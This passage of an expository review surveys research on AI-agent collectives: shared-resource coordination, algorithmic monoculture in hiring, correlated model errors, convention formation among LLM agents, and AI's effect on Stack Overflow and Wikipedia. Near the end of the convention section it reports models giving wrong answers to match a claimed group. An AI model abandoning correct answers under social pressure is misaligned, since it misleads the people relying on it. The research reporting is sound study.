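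Each environment needed a different remedy. On the computing budget, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value lifted Claude teams of four and eight above the coordinator. Among the assistants, letting only a lead place the order did no better than rerunning the failed episodes. A check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1 percent of Opus 5's failed episodes, compared with 45.5 percent for a plain rerun. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator.

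The coordinator's advantage comes partly from seeing every request at once, which real users may not want to allow. The experiments show that giving agents different goals is not enough to make them share a resource well, and that teams can waste it by doing too little as well as by crowding. Because every team consisted of copies of one model, the experiments don't show how much of the gap was due to similarity.

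### Two firms with the same ranking

Algorithmic monoculture can cause losses even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available.

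Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, a ranking's probability is divided by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If that factor is 2 for the firms' own evaluators and about 2.17 for the algorithm, the evaluators put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 60 percent. The table gives the average value of the person your firm hires.

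| Your firm | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Their hires then average 6.18 in quality, compared with 6.21 if neither firm had adopted it. This is the kind of prisoner's dilemma that automatic steering was thought to create.

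The loss arises with the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the candidate ranked second on a list that may be wrong. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get a new assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two conditions are sufficient for this effect.

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. This is equivalent to saying that the firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with the shared one, if both are equally accurate.
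- The firm hiring second gets a better person on average when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though they make worse hires overall when both use it. The Mallows model always satisfies both conditions, but other models of error don't. In the Plackett-Luce model, a shared ranking does no harm. In another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by copying its competitor's list than by using an equally accurate list of its own.

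The theorem also applies only to algorithms that are not too much better than people, because a near-perfect ranking would give the two firms the two best candidates. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small, about 4 percent in one case and a fraction of a percent in another with three firms, although they can construct cases with much larger losses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

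### Who gains from a shared algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan measured welfare by the quality of the people the firms hired. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, also considered the applicants' interests. In their model, many firms agree on what makes a good applicant but see only a noisy score for each one. Applicants have their own preferences among the firms and accept the offer they like best.

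Firms do worse when they share a hiring algorithm than when they score applicants independently, and the gap grows with the number of firms. If scores are independent and their errors are not too extreme, a strong applicant will almost certainly score well with at least one firm, so together the firms hire nearly all the best applicants. With a shared score, a good applicant who gets an unlucky score gets the same score at every firm.

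Applicants, however, are better off on average. Someone with a high shared score gets offers from every firm, so everyone hired gets their first choice. With independent scores, a person may get only one offer, from a firm far down their list. Monoculture does not leave more people without work in this model, because the number of jobs is fixed. It does change who misses out, and some strong applicants have a better chance of their first choice but a higher risk of getting no job. A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of sending many applications, since every firm judges the applicant by the same score.

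Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested these predictions by having 20 language models rate real résumés and job descriptions. In simulated markets, applicants got the firms they liked best when every firm used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to be hired, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than randomly selected ones, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

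### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models reduces these problems only if the models behave differently. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

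Later measurements suggest that this remains true of newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers use a standard formula for how many independent judges would provide as much information as n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

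n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges, made by using two styles of prompt with each of five smaller open models, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to about 1.4. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone.

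Even the error correlations between every pair of models don't determine how often all the models in a larger group will fail together. Suppose three models each miss half of all questions. In one case, all three miss the same quarter of the questions, and a different single model misses each of the remaining quarters. In another, all three answer one quarter correctly, and a different pair misses each of the remaining quarters. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both cases, but all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

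In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, so no vote among them could have solved those problems. A statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1 percent. Because the estimate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

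How much of this agreement counts as monoculture is disputed. Two students who never met will both fail a very hard question without either copying the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. But a question's difficulty has to be estimated from the models' answers, so a weakness that all the models share makes a question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' similarity seemed to vanish, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies for comparison.

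A vote among ten models fails whether the models share a blind spot or face a question no model can answer. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because adding a different kind of model can correct only the shared blind spot.

Shared errors also only partly predict crowding. Researchers measure them on questions with one right answer, but the right choice on a congested road depends on what everyone else does. The 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini were equally similar in every version of the road game, yet they split almost evenly after the tip and crowded onto one road when one more sentence was added.

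## How populations of AI agents settle on a convention

The agents on the two roads did badly because they chose alike, but choosing alike is the goal when a group needs a convention. Groups of AI agents can reach one without a leader or any instruction to agree. The option a group will settle on often can't be predicted from an agent's first choice, but researchers have calculated it from how a single agent responds to others.

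### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied a very simple case in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each group started evenly split between two options with meaningless names, such as the letters k and z. A program then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others currently supported, and asked which option it would support. Agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice. Nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for agreeing.

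Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs, within an average of ten choices per agent. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

Let m be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0, and complete agreement gives m = 1 or m = −1. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent picks the first option is close to

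P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m = 0.2. With β = 0, the next agent picks it half the time, as if by coin flip. With β = 1, it does so about 60 percent of the time, which matches the option's present support. With β = 2, it does so 69 percent of the time, so the majority tends to grow.

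The group comes to rest when the share of agents picking an option equals the share already supporting it. That gives

m* = tanh(βm*),

which plays the same role as F(r) = r in Granovetter's crowds.

| Majority force β | Resting point m* | Share on the larger side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% |

The group stays near an even split when β is below 1. When β is above 1, the even split becomes unstable and the group drifts to one side or the other, with equal chances. Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which atoms tend to line up with the majority of the others.

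### The critical group size

With β = 2, about 2 percent of agents still stray from the majority at any moment. In a group of 50, that is about one agent, so the whole group soon agrees at some moment. In a group of 1,000, it is about 21 agents, so complete agreement practically never happens.

A larger group therefore needs a stronger majority force to agree completely. In a unanimous group, each agent strays with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) strays. This number falls to one when

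β = (ln N)/2,

where ln is the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold by asking when ordinary random fluctuations are large enough to carry the group from its resting point to unanimity. It is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the time needed to agree grows slowly with the size of the group. Below it, the time grows exponentially.

For most models, the majority force also weakened as the list of other agents got longer. The *critical group size* is the size at which the majority force drops to the threshold, which rises with group size. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

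In one simulation, the researchers started with 150 Llama agents and divided any group that failed to agree into its two camps. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. One group that stopped splitting had 25 members, which is consistent with the estimate of 30.

The majority force seems to measure a model's tendency to follow the majority more than its ability to identify it. To test whether weaker models had trouble seeing which option was ahead, De Marzo and colleagues gave models strings of up to 501 letters, with 40 to 60 percent of each of two letters, and asked which was more common. On the longest strings, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 percent, but only GPT-4 Turbo followed majorities in the social version of the task.

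The evidence for the critical sizes is weaker than the evidence for the equation. Two of five wordings of the instructions produced very different behaviour in Llama 3 70B, so its limit of 30 is specific to a particular wording. The direct measurement of how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree came from a single run.

The paper title's comparison with people is also loose. It uses Dunbar's number, an estimated limit of a few hundred relationships per person. ScienceAlert points out that this limit is debated, and that people coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

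### Newer models and built-in leanings

The models in that study are now old. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine others, including GPT-5 mini, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and several sizes of Qwen and Gemma. They also replaced the empty options with 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as pizza or pasta. Models have leanings on such questions, so the equation needs a second number, h:

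P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

Suppose that β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly split group picks its preferred opinion 69 percent of the time, and a group that starts evenly split will very probably end up there. But if more than about 72 percent of the agents start with the other opinion, the group stays with it, and about 94 percent of agents support a view that each would be inclined to reject in a balanced group. Now raise h to 0.3, so that an agent facing an even split picks its preferred opinion 77 percent of the time. The opposing majority can no longer hold, whatever its initial size. In general, a group can be stuck against its own leaning if β is above 1 and

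|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the boundary is at about 0.27.

More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. The researchers then tested the formula on 20 random pairs per model, using groups of 50 agents with 95 percent starting on the disfavoured side. Groups whose pairs fell inside the boundary stayed on the disfavoured side, and the others returned to their preferred opinion.

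The stuck groups are called misaligned, which means only that they hold the opposite convention from the one they would have chosen from an even start. A group of pizza-leaning agents stuck on pasta would count.

Outsiders can push a group into such a state. When 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the group switched to the side it disfavoured on a question about gender and sex, and it stayed there after the 35 left. On renewable energy, where the model's leaning was much stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The researchers could predict from β and h how many stubborn agents were needed to tip a group. The observed tipping points were close to the predictions on average, with some scatter between individual pairs.

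Group size had a different effect in these models. In three of them, tested with up to 500 agents, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the built-in leaning weakened. Larger groups may therefore be slightly easier to trap on the wrong side, and the decline in majority force that limited the older models may not be general. The researchers did not estimate new critical sizes.

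They also ran the models with reasoning off or at its minimum. In the two-road case, reasoning helped one model but left another stuck on a single road, so these results may not carry over to agents that reason before answering.

### The naming game

An agent in these experiments sees everyone's choice at once, but many human conventions, such as words and greetings, spread between people who meet a few others at a time and never see the whole population. Researchers study this with the *naming game*. In its simplest form, two players meet at random and one of them uses a name for an object. If the other player already knows the name, both forget all other names for the object. Otherwise, the other player adds it to the names they know. Simulated populations end up with a single name, and groups of people have done the same in laboratory versions of the game.

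Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for groups of 24 AI agents. Two agents at a time each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five meetings, including what its partners had played. The instructions didn't mention a population, so an agent had no reason to consider anyone beyond its current partner.

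All four models tested settled on a shared letter. Three did so by the 15th round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, in about the same number of rounds.

### How unbiased agents form a biased group

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though all were equally good, and the favoured letters differed between models. In simple cases, this reflected the agents' individual preferences. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and A became the convention.

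But groups also favoured some options when individual agents did not. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. They traced it in Llama 3.1 70B with only two letters to choose from, Q and M. An agent with no history picked M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, and after one meeting the average was 48.7 percent. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from half. A preference appeared at the third choice. The table compares histories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped.

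| What the agent remembers | Picks M when the history points to M | Picks Q when the history points to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches, with the partner playing this letter last | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match on the other letter, then a partner playing this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match on this letter | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Two matches on this letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

If the labels made no difference to the model, the two columns would be equal. Averaged over all eight histories, the agent picks M 56.3 percent of the time, and nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50 percent comes from the first row. M then spreads, because agents match on it more often as it becomes more common, and an agent that has matched on a letter almost always repeats it.

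A statistical test cannot prove that the agents started with no preference at all, and the naming game is known to magnify small preferences. Flint and colleagues later found groups that settle on the word their members initially disfavour, which is stronger evidence that interaction itself creates a preference.

### One committed agent or two-thirds of the group

Once a group had a convention, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough to overturn a convention. For the AI agents, the necessary share ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent with Llama 2.

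It took fewer committed agents to dislodge the letter that tended to lose when groups started fresh than the one that tended to win. Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned their weaker letter with no committed agents present. The figures for different models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five and had a different time limit. Still, these differences are unlikely to account for a range from 2 to 67 percent. A designer who relied on the human figure of 25 percent could greatly overestimate or underestimate the share of committed agents needed.

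### Did the agents already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data includes research on coordination games, so the models may be reproducing its results. They described the game to 14 models and asked them to identify it. Most identified a coordination game and the best next move, which is to repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that play would converge on one option. Barrie and Törnberg also point to a rule in the simulation code that narrows an agent's options to the last name that matched, which they say makes later agreement trivial.

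In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models whether they faced one partner or a whole population, and the models always answered one partner. An agent that followed the advice for two players and stuck with the first name that succeeded would make it harder for the population to agree, since different pairs would settle on different names. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that the narrowing rule treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why some names win more often or why a committed minority can overturn a convention.

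Groups of AI agents that have read about human conventions are poor evidence of how conventions arise in human societies. That reading does less to explain which option wins, because an agent can know that coordination games converge without knowing whether to converge on Q or M.

### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), three of the same researchers and Pastor-Satorras studied how the outcome depends on the number of agents. Running thousands of language-model agents through repeated games is expensive. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories, so the researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word after every one. These probabilities form the agent's *response policy*,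 which a simulated agent can use to choose its next move without running the model again.

In a preprint of the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the recorded probabilities with answers that one model, Phi-4, wrote. The two differed significantly for four of 64 histories, about as many as chance would produce. Groups simulated from the policies also reached nearly the same results as groups of live models.

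The study covered four models and eleven pairs of words with known social associations, such as *short* and *tall* or *her* and *his*. In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial leaning in three ways:

- It amplified a leaning. Agents that somewhat preferred *Mexican* to *American* formed groups that chose *Mexican* more often than single agents did.
- It created one. Agents with no preference between *White* and *African* formed groups that favoured *African*.
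- It reversed one. Agents that initially preferred *straight* to *gay* formed groups that favoured *gay*.

The standard naming game, with a fixed bias for each player, produces only the first effect. AI agents can produce the others because their preferences change with what they remember.

Agents' first choices most clearly failed to predict a group's convention when the options were *her* and *his*. Individual agents from all four models had nearly identical leanings, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on *her*, while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on *his*. Someone who tested only single agents would have expected all four models to settle on the same word.

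### Larger groups are easier to predict

As groups grew, their choice became more certain. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups choosing between *White* and *African* settled on *African*.

| Agents in the group | Share of runs ending on *African* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a word that gains an early lead by chance soon fills every agent's memory, and the group agrees on it before the agents' shared tendencies have had much influence. In a large group, these chance leads largely cancel out, and the shared tendencies decide the result. Macy and Evtushenko's simulated crowds also became more predictable as they grew.

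The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between *short* and *tall*, to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between *Black* and *White*. Group size could also change which word won. Individual Llama agents preferred *straight*, and the preference reversed to *gay* only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would have suggested the wrong word for larger groups.

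This is consistent with the critical group sizes that De Marzo and colleagues measured. They tested whether a group would agree at all when each agent saw everyone's choice. In the naming game, agents meet one partner at a time and nearly all groups agree, so the open question is which word they choose.

### Calculating the outcome

Flint and colleagues also calculated what an infinitely large group would do. Their method, *mean-field theory*, replaces individual chance meetings with averages. Let x_k be the share of agents with a particular history k in memory. It changes according to

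dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The term −x_k covers agents that leave state k because another meeting changes their memory, and the double sum covers those that enter it. The product x_i x_j is the probability that an agent with history i meets one with history j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has history k. The response policy determines P_k(i, j). For example, if the first agent picks M 90 percent of the time and its partner picks M 60 percent of the time, the first agent will add "I played M, my partner played M" to its memory 54 percent of the time.

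The Q and M results allow a small version of the calculation by hand. Suppose that Llama 3.1 agents remembered only their latest meeting. After a match, they would repeat M 99.0 percent of the time and Q 99.7 percent. After a mismatch, they would switch to the partner's letter 95.1 percent of the time if it was M and 99.5 percent if it was Q. If f is the share of choices that are M, the group comes to rest when

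f = 0.990f² + 0.956f(1 − f) + 0.003(1 − f)².

The three terms cover agents that have just matched on M, mismatched, and matched on Q. Starting from an even split, the share of M falls to 48.7 percent after one step and eventually to about 6 percent. These agents, which have shorter memories, would settle on Q, while in the experiment, where agents remembered five meetings, M was the stronger letter. The model, the words and the rewards are the same, so a forecaster who ignored memory length could predict the wrong convention.

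Flint and colleagues used the full policies to look for states in which the shares stop changing, then checked whether each was stable, meaning that a few deviating agents would return to the convention instead of spreading their own word. For most combinations of model and words, either agreement on the favoured word was the only stable state or agreement on either word was stable. In the second case, a group's starting point determines which word it settles on, and large groups that started with empty memories always settled on the favoured one. For Llama agents choosing between *less* and *more*, agreement on either word was unstable, and large simulated groups did remain mixed.

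These results count against the strong claim that nobody can infer a group's behaviour from its members. The calculation correctly predicts what large groups do using only one agent's responses and the rules for who meets whom, but the much simpler forecast from an agent's first choice fails. In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo says that one measured number is enough to predict a whole group, but also that evaluating models one at a time reveals little about a population. Both can be true because the usual evaluation tests a model in isolation, whereas the majority force describes how the model answers when it can see what others chose.

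### What the experiments leave out

Every group consisted of copies of a single model, so all the agents shared any quirk in its response policy. Such quirks accumulate, whereas in a more varied group they would tend to average out. In a statement about the 2026 study, City St George's, Flint's university, names mixed populations and realistic networks as the next steps. The rate equation could include two kinds of agent with separate policies, but nobody yet knows what would happen in a mixture of Qwen agents, whose groups choose *her*, and GPT-4o agents, whose groups choose *his*.

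In both lines of research, any agent could also meet or see any other. Groups in which agents interact only with their neighbours can behave differently, as the colour game showed. De Nobili (2026) has begun to study identical agents on a square grid in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, using a method that separates their conformity from their built-in bias.

The calculations also require a small number of options. With a memory of five meetings, two words give 1,365 possible histories, but ten words would give more than 10 billion, far too many to record one by one. Agents that talk freely have no fixed list of possible histories. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Larger groups still became more biased and more predictable, but they have not yet established whether reversals also occur.

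These games had low stakes and no right answers. De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier, but easier agreement would not always help. Dolan describes a related experiment in which models judged simple images, for example by picking the line that matched another in length. The models made no mistakes alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen those answers. They did so more often when the group supposedly consisted of scientists or judges than when it consisted of children or chatbots.

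## How AI changes what people share and what a group knows

Groups of AI agents can agree on a word without knowing anything, because in those games any word works as well as another. For a group to pool knowledge, people also have to write down what they know, their contributions have to differ enough to be worth combining, and the people who need them have to see them. AI now affects each of these steps, sometimes in opposite directions. Programmers have nearly stopped asking questions on their largest public question site, while advice forums on Reddit have carried on much as before. Writers who used AI ideas produced stories that were better but more alike, yet in another experiment AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied.

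### From public questions to private answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them. Anyone who has the same problem later can read the answer, along with comments that correct it or point out that it no longer works. A programmer who asks a chatbot usually gets help sooner, but nobody else sees the exchange. This helps the programmer but leaves later readers worse off, so it resembles a cooperation problem even though nobody means to be selfish.

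Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured how much posting on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 by comparing it with four similar sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

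Their method, *difference-in-differences*, measures how much more the affected group changed than the comparison group. Suppose posts fall by 30 percent on the affected site and 6 percent on comparable sites. The relative fall is about 25 percent, because 0.70 divided by 0.94 is about 0.75.

Over the six months after the release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 percent relative to the other sites, and by late April 2023 the gap had reached about 25 percent. Stack Overflow's weekly posts dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000. They had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, so the site went through nearly three years' worth of decline in six months. The average effect on questions alone was smaller, about 10 percent, and less statistically certain.

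Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25 percent as a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. The estimate could also be too high if something else drove people away from Stack Overflow in the same months without affecting the comparison sites. The timing and the pattern across topics suggest that ChatGPT was the main cause. Posts about widely used programming languages, for which the model had the most training data, fell the most.

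Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, reached a similar result with a different method. They built a stand-in for Stack Overflow from a mix of other popular websites, weighted to match Stack Overflow's traffic before ChatGPT appeared. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer daily visitors than the stand-in, a 12 percent gap. Questions on its most popular topics also declined, but posting in Reddit communities on the same topics did not. Burtch and colleagues attribute this difference to stronger social ties in the Reddit communities.

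### Which questions disappeared

The two studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after the release, which suggests that newcomers were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posting fell by only about 8 percent among first-time posters, but by more than 20 percent among people with one to 100 earlier posts and about 15 percent among the most prolific. The studies defined newcomers differently and used different comparison groups, and neither result rules out the other.

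In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions posted between 2020 and 2025, beginning with those about Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent before ChatGPT to under 7 percent three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Basic and intermediate questions declined mainly in topics where many earlier questions already existed and had presumably helped to train the models.

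A share can rise even when the underlying number falls. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly counts from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

If the mix of basic and advanced questions that Han and colleagues found for Python held across the site, basic questions fell by about 99 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, and advanced questions fell by about 86 percent, from roughly 16,000 a month to 2,200. People stopped asking nearly all their questions in public, starting with the easy ones, rather than switching to harder ones.

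### How much of the collapse is due to AI

The number of questions had almost halved in the eight years before ChatGPT. Techzine notes that many users blame hostile moderators as well as AI. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) says AI sped up the decline. It counts 25,566 questions for December 2024, while Cornelißen counts 17,915. The database leaves out deleted questions, which may explain some of the difference.

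The site received 969 questions in September 2026. By a rough calculation, it would have received about 82,000 if it had kept shrinking at its average rate from 2014 to 2022, about 7 percent a year.

The controlled estimate of 25 percent covers only the first months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend it past May 2023 because better models became available in Russia and China and became able to do mathematics, so the comparison sites were also affected. No comparable estimate exists for the rest of the decline.

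Some of the decline may come from the site's own users reacting to each other. Experienced and expert users cut back on answers more than on questions, and the researchers suggest that answering earns less recognition when fewer people are looking. Fewer answers then give people less reason to ask. A question site can therefore stay busy or stay empty, and a moderate push from outside can move it from one state to the other, just as a small change in who is in a crowd can determine whether a riot starts or only one person breaks a window. If this is happening, AI's effect on the site would be much larger than its effect on one programmer's habits suggests.

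Stack Overflow disputes that the figures show a loss of knowledge. One of its executives, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that people now reach the same knowledge in other ways, including through AI models trained on the site. In the company's 2026 survey, 64 percent of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, though some said they visited to check answers from AI. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* notes that question counts don't measure how many people still read the roughly 24 million questions already there.

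Old answers can stay useful for years, but they can't cover software written after they were posted. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can make up for this from documentation and code alone. He also describes a smaller version of the problem inside companies, where five colleagues each ask their own agent the same question and get five slightly different answers. *Coding Alone?* found that developers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public reviews and discussions.

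### Why Reddit did not follow

If chatbots replaced every kind of public question, Reddit's advice communities should have shrunk too. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on matters such as law, money and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities, where people mostly share projects and photos. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts to the advice communities rose by about 5 percent relative to the hobby ones. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, a fall of more than 3.4 percent is unlikely, though other researchers have reported a fall of about 8 percent.

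Running the same analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release often produced "effects" as large as those in the published studies. Posts to communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18 percent after the release. But those communities had already been losing about 18 percent a year relative to the hobby groups for at least five years, so the drop may not be a result of people turning to chatbots.

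This is a reason for caution about every estimate of this kind, though less so for Stack Overflow, where the decline sped up abruptly at the release and nearly all new questions have since disappeared, which slow drift does not explain. The six-month window was also early. Over a longer window ending in November 2025, posts to the advice communities rose by 24 percent relative to the hobby groups, but Google had meanwhile signed a deal to license Reddit's content and changed its search pages, so the rise cannot be attributed to chatbots.

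The contrast between the two sites has at least two possible explanations. People may go to Reddit for company as well as facts, as Burtch and colleagues suggest, or Reddit may have gained readers from search engines while Stack Overflow lost them. Either way, a chatbot's ability to answer questions did not determine whether people kept asking such questions in public.

### Readers who no longer arrive

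Wikipedia's editors start out as visitors. Most visitors never edit, but when an AI answer makes a visit unnecessary, the site can lose a future editor as well as a reader.

Google made AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare search visits to the English and German versions of about half a million articles, and to the English and French versions of a similar number, through December 2024. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.5 percent relative to the German ones and by 4.8 percent relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

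Only about 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole effect fell on those readers, and they also make up about 40 percent of search visits, the effect on them was about 12 to 14 percent. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the measure the study used.

The same feature seems to have helped Reddit. Another study, which Ibrahim and Zaki cite, found that AI Overviews raised the number of comments by 12 percent in the Reddit communities that Google indexes, with no detectable change in posts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that the summaries cite Reddit unusually often for a site that seldom ranks near the top of ordinary results, whereas Wikipedia already ranked high and had more to lose. So whether a summary draws readers away from a source or sends them to it may depend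 on how visible the source was before.

Wikipedia's total loss of human readers has become hard to measure because so many of its visitors are bots. Pew Research Center puts bot page views at more than 88 billion in 2025. That year, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, found that a surge of apparently human traffic came from bots designed to escape detection. After it corrected the figures, human page views were down roughly 8 percent from the year before. The foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirms that human readership is still declining, particularly from search engines, but gives no exact figure because the methods for detecting bots have changed.

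The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the total number of active Wikipedia editors fell again, with steep drops in new accounts and in editors of smaller-language Wikipedias. The foundation connects this to people seeing fewer links to Wikipedia, which is plausible, but the report has no comparison group to separate the effect of AI from the effects of video platforms or the site's age.

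### A model of knowledge collapse

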